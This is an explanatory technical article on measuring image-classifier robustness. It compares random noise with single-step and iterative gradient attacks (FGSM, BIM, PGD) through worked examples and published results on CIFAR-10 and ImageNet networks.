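# Iterative gradient attacks and random noise as tests of classifier robustness

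## What it means to test a classifier with perturbed inputs

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list. For example, it might label a photograph "cat" or "lorry". Its robustness is its ability to keep giving the right label when the input changes slightly. Researchers usually measure robustness by slightly altering (perturbing) inputs that the classifier labels correctly and counting how often the label becomes wrong. They can choose the alteration at random, or compute it from the classifier itself to make a wrong label as likely as possible. The two methods give very different results for most image classifiers.

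In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that a perturbation too small for a person to see, when computed for the purpose, can make a neural network mislabel a picture that it had labelled correctly. Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example, and current papers such as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still start from this founding observation. The same networks tolerated much larger random noise, a discrepancy that Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard set out to explain mathematically in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015). According to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Szegedy and colleagues also found that an adversarial example made for one network often fooled others with a different design or different training data, and that shallow linear models had the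 same weakness, so depth alone could not be the cause.

### Scores, loss and errors

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Researchers usually scale these to lie between 0 and 1. The numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space of d = 3,072 dimensions, much as two numbers give a point on a map. A perturbation r moves the image from the point x to the point x + r.

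*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) describes how a network classifies an input in two steps. The network first computes a score z for every class. It then turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_c), where the sum runs over all classes c, and outputs the class with the highest probability. An error can be expressed in terms of the difference between the highest score among the wrong classes and the score of the right class. If a picture of a cat scores 5.0 for "cat", 3.5 for "dog" and 1.0 for "frog", the difference is 3.5 − 5.0 = −1.5. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) counts the classifier as fooled once this difference reaches zero.

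The loss is a number that measures how badly the classifier does on one input. It is usually cross-entropy, −ln p_y, where p_y is the probability that the network gives to the true label y. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. Training lowers the loss by changing the network's weights, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and raises the loss by changing the input. To choose that change, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, a list of d numbers that show how fast the loss would rise as each input coordinate increased.

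Loss is an imperfect measure of error because a correctly classified input can have a higher loss than a misclassified one. Suppose there are three classes and the true one comes first. Probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 give a correct label with a loss of 0.92, while probabilities of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05 give a wrong label with a loss of only 0.80. An attacker who kept the point with the highest loss would keep the correctly classified one. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) describes a small three-class network in which the highest-loss point within the permitted region still gets the right label.

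A classifier divides the input space into regions, one or more for each label. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted label changes, and the error set, E, is the set of inputs that the classifier labels wrongly. The boundary depends only on the classifier, while the error set also depends on the true labels. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, assume, as most of this literature does, that small perturbations don't change the true label, so a slightly altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat. On that assumption, a correctly labelled input enters the error set when a small perturbation moves it across the boundary, so its distance to the boundary is also its distance to the nearest error.

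### How large a change is

Two common measures of a perturbation's size are the ℓ∞ norm and the ℓ2 norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single coordinate. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared coordinate changes. If three coordinates change by 0.03, −0.04 and 0, the ℓ∞ norm is 0.04 and the ℓ2 norm is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05.

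The two norms nearly agree on three coordinates, but on a whole image they can rank perturbations in opposite orders. Shifting all 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, or eight steps on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale, gives an ℓ∞ norm of about 0.03 and an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74. Changing only one coordinate, from 0 to 1, gives a norm of 1 in both cases, so this change is about 32 times larger than the first in ℓ∞ but smaller in ℓ2.

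The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change that a test allows, measured in a stated norm. It defines a region around the input, which is a cube for ℓ∞ and a ball for ℓ2. Testers usually also keep every pixel within its valid range, and they choose ε small enough that a person would hardly notice the change. A budget means little without its norm, because a change of 0.5 to a CIFAR-10 image is faint in ℓ2 but can turn most of the image grey in ℓ∞.

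### Worst-case and average-case robustness

An input has worst-case robustness at budget ε if no error lies within ε of it. Ford and colleagues define a whole classifier's robustness as the probability that a randomly drawn clean input is more than ε from the error set. One can also drop the budget and report the distance to the nearest error. Fawzi and colleagues use a close variant, the length of the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changes the label, averaged over inputs.

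Average-case robustness is the probability that a randomly perturbed input is still classified correctly. Ford and colleagues call it corruption robustness, while others, including Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), call it probabilistic robustness. Their benchmark, *PRBench*, compares 229 trained models on this measure. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) interprets the probability as the long-run proportion of independently drawn perturbations that leave the label unchanged. The value depends on both the distribution and the size of the noise, so both should be reported with it.

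Worst-case robustness guarantees perfect average-case robustness at the same budget, because if there are no errors within the budget, a random draw from within it cannot hit one. High average-case robustness does not guarantee worst-case robustness. For example, an input could lie at the centre of a circle of radius 1, with all the errors in a thin wedge. The wedge's tip is 0.1 from the centre, and it widens outwards until it covers 1% of the circle's edge. The classifier labels a random point on the edge correctly 99% of the time, but anyone who knows where the wedge is can find an error at a distance of only 0.1.

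If the error set is every point more than 0.9 from the centre, instead of the wedge, worst-case robustness is perfect at a budget of 0.5, yet a random point on the edge of the circle is always wrong. This is consistent with the guarantee above because the noise is twice as large as the budget. Comparing the results of two tests therefore requires knowing how large the perturbations were in each.

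In 3,072 dimensions, random noise can usually miss a nearby error even when the boundary is flat, so the wedge is only a convenient shape to draw. Ford and colleagues calculate that if a linear classifier errs on 1% of random perturbations with a typical length of 5.54, its nearest error is only 0.23 away.

Trained networks show the same split between random noise and gradient attacks. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way, and it labelled 94.85% of clean test images correctly. They then drew 100 uniformly random perturbations for each correctly labelled image, changing each coordinate by at most 8/255, and the label stayed correct in 97.64% of cases. Under a 20-step gradient attack, the network's accuracy was 0.0%. (The attack figure covers all test images and the noise figure only those the network first labelled correctly, but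 that hardly matters with a gap this large.) When the noise could change each coordinate by up to 0.12, the label stayed correct in only 47.07% of cases, and with Gaussian noise at the same nominal setting, in 30.6%.

An average over images can also hide a minority that are misclassified more often. In the same experiment at 8/255, 89.82% of the correctly labelled images kept their label in at least 99% of the draws, which leaves roughly one image in ten with a noticeably higher failure rate than the 97.64% might suggest. Some researchers make a threshold of this sort the goal. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes requiring the right label for most perturbations instead of all, arguing that training against the worst case is too conservative. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, object that the permitted share of failures is another number to justify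 and makes the result harder to interpret. That seems right, although a worst-case test already has a number of the same kind, ε.

### What a found error proves and a failed search does not

Nobody can check every input within the budget for a network of realistic size, so testers sample or search instead. Mu and Lim put the number of neighbours of a single image from MNIST, a collection of small greyscale handwritten digits, at more than 10^200. The tests in this report differ in how much gradient information they use. The random-noise test adds noise drawn without any knowledge of the model and checks the predicted label. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes one gradient, at the original input, and moves every coordinate by ε in the direction that raises the loss. The Basic Iterative Method (BIM) takes many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each and clipping the result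 to the budget. Many researchers call the same iteration projected gradient descent (PGD) and usually start it from a random point within the budget.

All of these tests are conclusive only when they find an error. If a test finds a misclassified input within the budget, anyone can confirm the error by running the classifier once on that input, regardless of how the tester found it. If the test finds nothing, there may be no error, or the search may have gone the wrong way. Mu and Lim likewise treat a successful attack as conclusive and say that an unsuccessful one gives no information about whether an error exists.

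Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on worst-case robustness. If a classifier gets 950 of 1,000 images right and an attack finds errors near 400 of those, the classifier is robust on at most 550 images, or 55%. A better attack might lower this bound to 30% or even zero, but no attack can raise it.

The bound has often been loose. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) tested several recently proposed defences with attacks that use no gradients. These attacks found errors that earlier tests had missed and cut the defences' accuracy to near zero. Even a strong gradient search can miss many errors. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) reports gaps of more than 22 percentage points between the bound from a large PGD run and the bound from another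 attack, on a network trained specifically to resist attacks.

An attack can show that an error exists but cannot rule errors out, because the point it finds gives only a lower bound on the worst loss within the budget. Proving that there is no error requires a certificate, which is an upper bound on that loss. If the upper bound is too low for an error, no attack within the budget can succeed, including attacks that nobody has invented. A failure to certify does not show that an error exists. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) computes an upper bound of this kind for networks with one hidden layer. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues say that verification methods require a lot of computation and are usually limited to particular types of classifier.

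When no errors are found, random noise is slightly more informative than gradient attacks because it provides some evidence of average-case robustness. If a classifier correctly labels 100 independent draws around an input, we can conclude with 95% confidence that it mislabels fewer than about 3% of such draws. This is still very little evidence about the worst case. All 100 draws would miss the wedge in the drawing above, which covers 1% of the circle, about 37% of the time.

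## How the Basic Iterative Method works and how it differs from one gradient step

FGSM relies on one gradient of the loss for the whole distance, while BIM recomputes it along the way and can change direction.

### One gradient, one step

Let g be the gradient at the input x. For a small perturbation r, the loss is approximately

L(x + r) ≈ L(x) + g₁r₁ + g₂r₂ + … + g_d r_d.

This is the linearised loss: it treats the loss as a flat slope around x. An attacker who trusts it has to make the sum as large as possible without changing any coordinate by more than ε. The coordinates don't affect one another in this sum, so the attacker can choose each separately. If g_i is positive, the best choice is r_i = +ε, and if it is negative, r_i = −ε. The term is then worth ε|g_i| in either case, which is the most it can be. Together these choices give the FGSM perturbation,

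r = ε · sign(g),

where the sign is +1, −1 or 0. The linearised loss rises by ε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|), and no other perturbation in the ℓ∞ cube raises it further. For an ℓ2 budget, the best direction is the gradient itself, scaled to length ε.

FGSM therefore finds the exact solution to a linear approximation of the problem. For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, that solution is also the worst point in the cube. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, the paper that introduced FGSM, tested it on a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. At ε = 0.25, on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the error rate rose to 99%. With the same ε, FGSM made a small non-linear network mislabel 89.4% of its MNIST test images. The paper presented such results as evidence that neural networks behave almost linearly. Where they don't,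 FGSM can miss an error that an attack taking a less direct route would find.

### Many gradients, many small steps

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, introduced BIM as a simple extension of FGSM. It starts at the original image, X₀ = X, and repeats the update

X_{N+1} = Clip{X_N + α · sign(∇L(X_N, y))},

where α is the step size, y is the true label and ∇L is the gradient at the current image, which changes from step to step. Each step is a small FGSM attack with budget α, so BIM assumes only that the loss is nearly linear over a distance of α.

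The clipping rule keeps every coordinate within ε of its original value and within the valid pixel range. With ε = 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, a pixel value that starts at 100 can end anywhere from 84 to 116, and one that starts at 250 can end anywhere from 234 to 255. The limits are always computed from the original image, so the steps together cannot change any value by more than ε.

Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1, the smallest change that an 8-bit image can store, and took min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps. That gives 5 steps at ε = 4, 10 at ε = 8 and 20 at ε = 16. They chose this rule by judgement, to allow enough steps for a pixel to change by the full ε, with a few to spare, while keeping the amount of computation manageable. Each step needs its own gradient, so at ε = 16 BIM computes 20 gradients, while FGSM computes one.

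The same paper introduced a variant, the iterative least-likely-class method. ImageNet, the photograph collection used in the experiments, has 1,000 classes, many of them close relatives, and an attack that merely lowers the score of the right class may turn one breed of sled dog into another. The variant instead picks the class that the network considers least likely for the original image, and takes steps that lower the loss for that class:

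X_{N+1} = Clip{X_N − α · sign(∇L(X_N, y_LL))}.

The minus sign is there because the attacker now wants the network to give the label y_LL. This makes the attack targeted, whereas BIM accepts any wrong label. (The manual *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes the original BIM as targeted at the least likely class, which confuses the two.)

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a classifier has two inputs and two classes. Its margin m, the score of the right class minus the score of the wrong one, is

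m = 1 − x₁ − 0.2x₂ + 0.6x₁x₂,

and a negative margin is an error. The original input is (0, 0), where m = 1, and the budget is ε = 1 in ℓ∞, so the attacker can move anywhere in the square from −1 to 1 on both axes. With two classes, the loss rises whenever the margin falls.

At (0, 0), increasing x₁ lowers the margin at a rate of 1, and increasing x₂ lowers it at a rate of 0.2. FGSM therefore increases both by 1 and lands on (1, 1). The linearised margin there is 1 − 1 − 0.2 = −0.2, which would be an error. The real margin is 0.4, because the product term 0.6x₁x₂ adds 0.6. The linearisation misses this term because its value and slope are both zero at (0, 0). FGSM would also fail with a smaller budget, because the margin at (t, t) is 0.4 + 0.6(1 − t)², which never falls below 0.4.

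BIM with a step of 0.25 starts along the same diagonal and then leaves it:

| Step | Position | Margin | Direction of the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 1.00 | x₁ up, x₂ up |
| 1 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.74 | x₁ up, x₂ up |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.55 | x₁ up, x₂ down |
| 3 | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.31 | x₁ up, x₂ down |
| 4 | (1, 0) | 0.00 | x₁ up, x₂ down |
| 5 | (1, −0.25) | −0.10 | x₁ up, x₂ down |

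BIM starts decreasing x₂ at (0.5, 0.5) because increasing x₂ raises the margin once x₁ is above 1/3. x₁ had already passed that value, but the attack can change direction only when it next computes a gradient. On the fifth step x₁ would reach 1.25, so it is clipped to 1, and the decrease in x₂ causes a classification error. Three more steps would take BIM to (1, −1), where the margin is −0.4, the lowest in the square.

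The number of steps matters even in this small case. BIM needs four steps to reach the edge of the square, and after those four it is exactly on the decision boundary. The original rule allows five steps, which is 1.25 times the four that fit in the budget.

The errors in the square form a thin sliver along its right-hand edge, below x₂ = 0. The sliver's area is 0.144 out of 4, so about 3.6% of uniform noise draws land on an error. A hundred draws would find at least one error about 97% of the time, so random noise would probably expose an error that FGSM misses. This depends on there being only two dimensions, but it shows that a failed FGSM attack does not even imply that errors are rare.

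### Random starts, restarts and the choice of steps

Some researchers call BIM iterative FGSM, or I-FGSM, according to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). Another name, PGD, became common after Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described the attack as an ordinary constrained optimisation method that follows the gradient and then projects the result back onto the permitted region. *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) lists projection as one difference between PGD and BIM, which clips. For an ℓ∞ budget the two operations are the same, because clipping a point to a cube gives the nearest point in the cube. The remaining difference is PGD's random start, which adds uniform noise between −ε and +ε to every coordinate. The *Adversarial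 Robustness Toolbox* implements BIM as ℓ∞ PGD with the random start switched off.

BIM is deterministic, so if it fails on an image once, it will fail every time. A random start puts the attack on a different path, so a tester can run it repeatedly and count the image as robust only if every run fails. These restarts can only lower the measured accuracy. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports that most attacks benefit from restarts, especially against networks trained to be robust, because restarts explore more of the space.

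Mądry and colleagues attacked an MNIST network that they had trained on PGD examples, at ε = 0.3. The network correctly labelled 95.6% of the test images under FGSM, 93.2% under one PGD run of 40 steps, and 91.8% under one run of 100 steps. With 20 restarts, accuracy fell to 90.4% for 40 steps and 89.3% for 100. Twenty restarts of 40 steps lowered accuracy more than a single run of 100 steps, but took eight times as many steps in total. On a similarly trained CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255, accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20.

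The step size and the number of steps must be chosen together, because their product limits how far the attack can move. An attack that starts at the original input must cover a distance of ε to reach the edge of the cube, but one that starts at a random point may have to cross its full width of 2ε. Mądry and colleagues used steps of 0.01 on MNIST with ε = 0.3, so 40 steps cover 0.4, which is enough to reach any face from the centre but not to cross the full width of 0.6. In the two-dimensional example, every start eventually leads to an error, but from (−1, 1) it takes eleven steps of 0.25 instead of five. Larger steps would cross the region sooner, but the attack would move farther before recomputing the gradient.

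Running an iterative attack for too few steps can make an ordinary network look robust. In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network with unusually strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Against a five-step PGD attack, it kept 7.11% accuracy, compared with 0.12% for a network without the penalty. Against a 100-step attack, its accuracy was below 0.1%, so the apparent advantage came entirely from stopping the attack early.

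It is harder to say whether many restarts eventually find the worst point. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several images. Because the runs ended at many points far apart from one another but with very similar losses, the researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find a much higher loss. The evidence is encouraging, but it comes from a small number of images, and the conjecture covers only such attacks. The gap of more than 22 percentage points mentioned earlier was between PGD and an attack that works differently.

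### The first comparison on ImageNet

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues tested the attacks on Inception v3, then a leading image network, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and budgets from 2 to 128 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. Even at the smallest budget, FGSM cut accuracy by about half. Larger budgets made little difference until ε = 32, after which accuracy slowly fell to almost zero. This later drop is weak evidence about the network, because at ε = 128 FGSM adds so much noise that people cannot recognise the picture either.

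BIM did better than FGSM at budgets below 48 and then stopped improving. The least-likely-class variant was much stronger, and made the network mislabel most images even at small budgets. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, gave exact figures for an Inception v3 network with no defence, which labelled 78.3% of the unaltered images correctly:

| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
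|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Iterative least-likely-class | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

The entries are the percentages of images that the network still labelled correctly. FGSM left between 31% and 37% over roughly the same range, so using twenty gradients instead of one lowered accuracy surprisingly little. BIM's 25.9% does not measure robustness, because the least-likely-class attack left only 0.7% with the same budget, step size and number of steps. Almost all the images that BIM failed to get mislabelled therefore had misclassified versions within the budget.

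The result is awkward because an undefended network should be easy to attack. It also held for all four separately trained networks in the paper, including one with different activation functions and one Inception v4. Under BIM at ε = 16, each network still classified between 21% and 27% of a sample of 1,000 images correctly.

BIM failed on about a third of the images that Kurakin's network had labelled correctly, but later teams reported success on nearly every image. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, attacked a publicly available Inception v3 with the same step size and rule for the number of steps, and succeeded on 99.9% of images at ε = 15. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, reported 100% at ε = 16 with only ten steps. Both teams used only images that all of their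 networks classified correctly, but this cannot account for the difference, because Kurakin's one-third figure also covers only correctly labelled images, and images that every network gets right should, if anything, be harder to attack.

One possible explanation is that the gradient vanishes numerically. When a network is very confident in the right class, the loss is almost zero. If that class leads by 20 points, its probability is about 0.999999998, which rounds to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, making the loss exactly 0. FGSM and BIM use only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient still works, but one rounded to zero gives no direction, and one dominated by rounding error gives a meaningless direction. The least-likely-class method avoids this problem because it uses the loss for a class to which the network assigns almost no probability, and that loss is large on exactly these images.

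Lee and Chandrakasan showed that this happens in ordinary networks. They attacked images that had survived a first attack, this time aiming at the second most likely class. On one CIFAR-10 network at ε = 4/255, accuracy fell from 28.66% to 9.93% for FGSM and from 6.26% to 0.10% for PGD.

BIM's result barely changes as the budget quadruples from ε = 4 to ε = 16, which fits this explanation, since one would expect that pattern if the attack could not get started on a fixed group of images. The way Inception v3 is usually trained counts against the explanation. Lee and Chandrakasan found the effect to be weaker in networks with weight decay, and Inception v3 normally uses both weight decay and label smoothing, a training method that discourages complete confidence.

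Label smoothing is itself a possible cause. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) finds that label smoothing can defeat most gradient attacks without making a network robust, and that larger steps, restarts or a different starting point make the attacks work again. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) also shows gradient masking in a network trained with label smoothing and FGSM examples. But the public Inception v3 was presumably trained in the usual way too, and BIM worked on it almost every time. A difference in the attack code could also be the cause. None of these studies tested its explanation on the 2016 networks, so the cause remains unknown.

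### Errors that fit one network

BIM's perturbations are finer than FGSM's. FGSM changes every coordinate by the full ε, except those with a zero gradient or at the limit of the pixel range. BIM moves a coordinate back when its gradient changes sign between steps, so the coordinate may end up close to its original value. In the two-dimensional example, the perturbation has an ℓ2 length of 1.41 for FGSM and 1.03 for BIM, although both reach the ℓ∞ limit. Kurakin and colleagues observed that iterative perturbations did not ruin the image even at high ε.

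The finer perturbations made by iterative attacks are often more specific to the network they were made with. In their second 2016 paper, Kurakin and colleagues measured what share of the adversarial images mislabelled by one network were also mislabelled by another. Between two copies of Inception v3 that differed only in their random initialisation and the order of the training images, at ε = 16, the rate was 56% for FGSM, 46% for BIM and 13% for the least-likely-class method, which was the most effective of the three on the original network. When a mistake counted only if the right label was missing from the network's five best guesses, the rates were 50%, 15% and 8%.

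The paper suggested that iterative attacks overfit, much as a model can learn peculiarities of its training data that don't hold elsewhere, but it did not test the idea. Dong and colleagues did more to test it, attacking Inception v3 with one to ten steps. They found that success on other networks gradually fell as the number of steps rose. With ten steps, the iterative attack fooled Inception v3 on every image, compared with 72.3% for FGSM, but fooled Inception v4 on only 22.8%, compared with 28.2% for FGSM.

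Dong and colleagues then changed the attack in two ways. First, they added momentum, so that each step follows a running total of all the gradients so far instead of only the latest one, which makes the path less erratic. Momentum kept the success rate on Inception v3 at 100% and raised it on Inception v4 to 48.8%, well above FGSM. Second, they attacked three networks at once and tested the images on a fourth, Inception v3, which had not been used to make them. Here the plain iterative attack succeeded on 72.1% of images and FGSM on 45.7%. An attack that has to fool three networks cannot rely on the peculiarities of one, so this result supports the overfitting explanation. It also means that taking many steps does not by itself cause poor transfer.

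Perturbation size may also explain some of the difference. Dong and colleagues point out that steadier directions give perturbations with a larger ℓ2 norm, which may itself help them transfer. Comparing attacks at equal ε in ℓ∞ does not separate the effect of size from the effect of direction.

Later results are mostly consistent with this. Xie and colleagues found that adversarial examples made on Inception v3 with the plain iterative attack fooled Inception v4 on 14.8% of images, against 23.5% for FGSM. Randomly resizing and padding the image before each gradient, combined with momentum, raised the figure to 63.9%. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum* (2021) reports 25.7% for FGSM and 44.5% for the momentum attack on the same pair of networks. By the time of *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (2023), researchers had developed families of methods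 that alter the data, the source network, the loss or the optimiser, several of them designed to stop adversarial examples overfitting to the source.

Single-step examples usually transfer better than iterative ones, but there are exceptions. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, images made on Inception v4 fooled Inception v3 slightly more often with the iterative attack (35.8%) than with FGSM (32.7%), while Xie and colleagues found the reverse for the same pair (22.0% for the iterative attack and 26.4% for FGSM). PGD examples also transferred slightly better than FGSM examples between two copies of Mądry and colleagues' robust CIFAR-10 network, leaving 64.2% of images correctly classified compared with 67.0% for FGSM. The ranking seems to depend on the pair of networks and how they were trained.

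None of this matters when testing whether one particular classifier has an error within the budget, because an error counts even if no other network shares it. But if a tester has no access to the classifier's gradients and generates the images on a substitute model, a low success rate for BIM may reflect the substitute rather than the classifier.

### Photographs, blur and noise

Kurakin and colleagues also tested whether adversarial images still fool a classifier when photographed. They printed clean and adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone under ordinary indoor lighting, cropped the photographs automatically and gave them to Inception v3. They did not adapt the attacks to the camera. Their "destruction rate" considers only images that the network labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, and is the proportion of these that it labelled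 correctly again once photographed.

On randomly chosen images at ε = 16, the destruction rate was 12.5% for FGSM, 40.4% for BIM and 72.2% for the least-likely-class method. Photographing the images reversed the ranking of the attacks. The network correctly classified 36.3% of the FGSM images, 28.4% of the BIM images and 1.0% of the least-likely-class images in digital form, compared with 36.4%, 49.0% and 60.0% in the photographs.

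These rates come from small samples. Each experiment began with 102 images, and only about fifty were eligible for the FGSM and BIM rates. The difference between 12.5% and 40.4% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference at ε = 4, between 46.7% and 52.4%, is too small to distinguish from chance with this sample size.

A second experiment used only images that the network mislabelled with at least 80% confidence. The destruction rate fell to 5.1% for FGSM at ε = 16 but rose to 60.0% for BIM. Kurakin and colleagues concluded that iterative attacks often reach very high confidence through delicate combinations of pixel changes, which printing and photographing disturb. So the network's confidence in a BIM error is a poor guide to how well the error will survive.

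To find out which parts of the process undid the errors, they applied simpler alterations to 1,000 images by computer, again at ε = 16. Changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the FGSM and BIM errors. Blur, added Gaussian noise and JPEG compression undid many more, and could remove 80–90% of the errors from iterative methods, though none removed every error. When random noise restores the right label this often, most of the points around the misclassified image must be classified correctly. This means BIM has found a small pocket of errors that noise added to the original image would be unlikely to hit.

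## What a gap between single-step and iterative results says about curvature

If the loss were exactly linear across the budget, its gradient would be the same everywhere, so every BIM step would move in the same direction and BIM would end at the corner of the cube that FGSM reaches in one step. So when BIM finds an error that FGSM misses with the same budget, the gradient must have changed along the way, and the gradient at the original input was a poor guide to the loss further out. Curvature is the rate at which the gradient changes as the input moves, so a large gap between the two attacks is evidence of high curvature.

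This argument depends on both attacks starting from the original input and raising the same loss. PGD with a random start differs from FGSM in both its starting point and its number of gradient steps, so part of its advantage may come from the starting point instead of the extra gradients.

The gap also reflects the curvature of the loss more than that of the decision boundary. With three or more classes, cross-entropy is curved even for a linear classifier. Its gradient is a weighted average over the wrong classes, and the weights shift towards whichever class is becoming more likely. FGSM may therefore step between two wrong classes and reach neither, while BIM converges on one.

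### When one step goes wrong

Let p = sign(g) be the FGSM direction and α the distance that each coordinate moves. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, expand the loss along this line to second order:

L(x + αp) ≈ L(x) + α‖g‖₁ + ½α² pᵀHp.

Here ‖g‖₁ is the sum |g₁| + … + |g_d|, the slope that FGSM relies on. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives showing how the slope in each coordinate changes as any coordinate moves, and pᵀHp is the curvature along the FGSM direction. If it is negative, the loss rises more and more slowly and peaks at

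α* = ‖g‖₁ / |pᵀHp|.

The loss peaks at a step size of α* and returns to its clean-image value at 2α*. FGSM overshoots the peak if ε is larger than α*, and if ε is larger than 2α*, the attacked image has a lower loss than the clean one.

FGSM can also fail without overshooting, by moving toward the wrong corner. After a move of α along p, the gradient is approximately g + αHp. A coordinate's gradient changes sign once αHp is opposite in sign to g and larger in magnitude at that coordinate, which tends to happen soonest where g was small. BIM then reverses direction in that coordinate, while FGSM keeps the direction given by the initial gradient.

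The earlier two-dimensional example shows this second kind of failure. If the loss is −m, then g = (1, 0.2), ‖g‖₁ = 1.2 and pᵀHp = −1.2. The loss along the diagonal therefore peaks at α = 1, the edge of the square, so FGSM does not overshoot. But the gradient along the diagonal is (1 − 0.6α, 0.2 − 0.6α), and its second coordinate becomes negative once α passes 1/3, so FGSM ends in the wrong corner.

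### Why a small gap proves little

A small gap may mean that the loss is nearly linear or that the iterative attack is badly tuned. On the undefended Inception v3 described earlier, the loss was far from linear, but BIM failed to exploit this and did only slightly better than FGSM. For attacks aimed at the least likely class at ε = 16 on the same type of network, Kurakin and colleagues report 29.5% accuracy after one step and 0.7% after twenty, a drop too large for a nearly linear loss.

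Too few steps, or a loss that rounds to zero, can hide a gap in the same way. A large gap is more trustworthy than a small one because it is based on errors that BIM actually found. A tester can also measure curvature more directly by comparing the gradients at the original input and the FGSM point. This requires computing only one more gradient than FGSM does.

### Networks trained on single-step examples

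The largest gaps come from networks trained on single-step attacks. Adversarial training puts adversarial examples into the training data and recomputes them as the network changes. Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on ImageNet this way, replacing half of each batch of 32 images with examples made by taking one step towards the least likely class. They drew a new ε between 0 and 16 for each image, because networks trained at a fixed ε became robust only to that value.

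At ε = 16, the two networks labelled these shares of the images correctly:

| Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step, least likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| BIM | 25.9% | 23.2% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 0.7% | 1.5% |

The trained network was almost as accurate against the single-step attack as on clean images, but against BIM it did slightly worse than the network with no defence. Comparing 73.9% with 23.2% mixes two kinds of attack, since one aims at a particular class and the other accepts any wrong label. When both attacks have the same target, the gap is wider, with 73.9% accuracy against the single-step attack and 1.5% against the iterative one. Adversarial training increased this gap from 29 points to about 72, but barely changed the upper bound on worst-case robustness.

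In *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017), Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay found the same pattern on CIFAR-10. Their 110-layer network, trained by Kurakin's method, correctly classified 90.7% of images under the single-step attack at ε = 16, but only 9.2% under BIM at the smaller ε = 4.

The apparent gain depended on using the gradient. When Kurakin and colleagues trained a network with random signs instead of the gradient's signs, its accuracy under FGSM at ε = 16 was 32.7%, compared with 36.7% for a network with no adversarial training. They also saw no benefit from training on iterative examples, and suggested that it might require much larger networks. Mądry and colleagues later succeeded with this training on the smaller images of CIFAR-10, where their network's accuracy was only about ten points lower under 20 steps of PGD than under FGSM.

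### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested a network with FGSM, it was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. Its accuracy was 76.6% on clean images, 88.7% at ε = 8 and 87.0% at ε = 16. At ε = 8, the attack must have changed the network's prediction from wrong to right on at least 12% of the images.

They called this label leaking. FGSM uses the gradient of the loss for the true label, so the pattern of pixel increases and decreases it adds depends on that label. Suppose the network mistakes a photograph of a husky for a wolf. An attack on the label "husky" adds a pattern that appeared with huskies throughout training, and the network may recognise that pattern and classify the image correctly. Kurakin and colleagues count a label as leaked if the network classifies the image correctly when the attack uses the true label but incorrectly when the attack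 does not use it.

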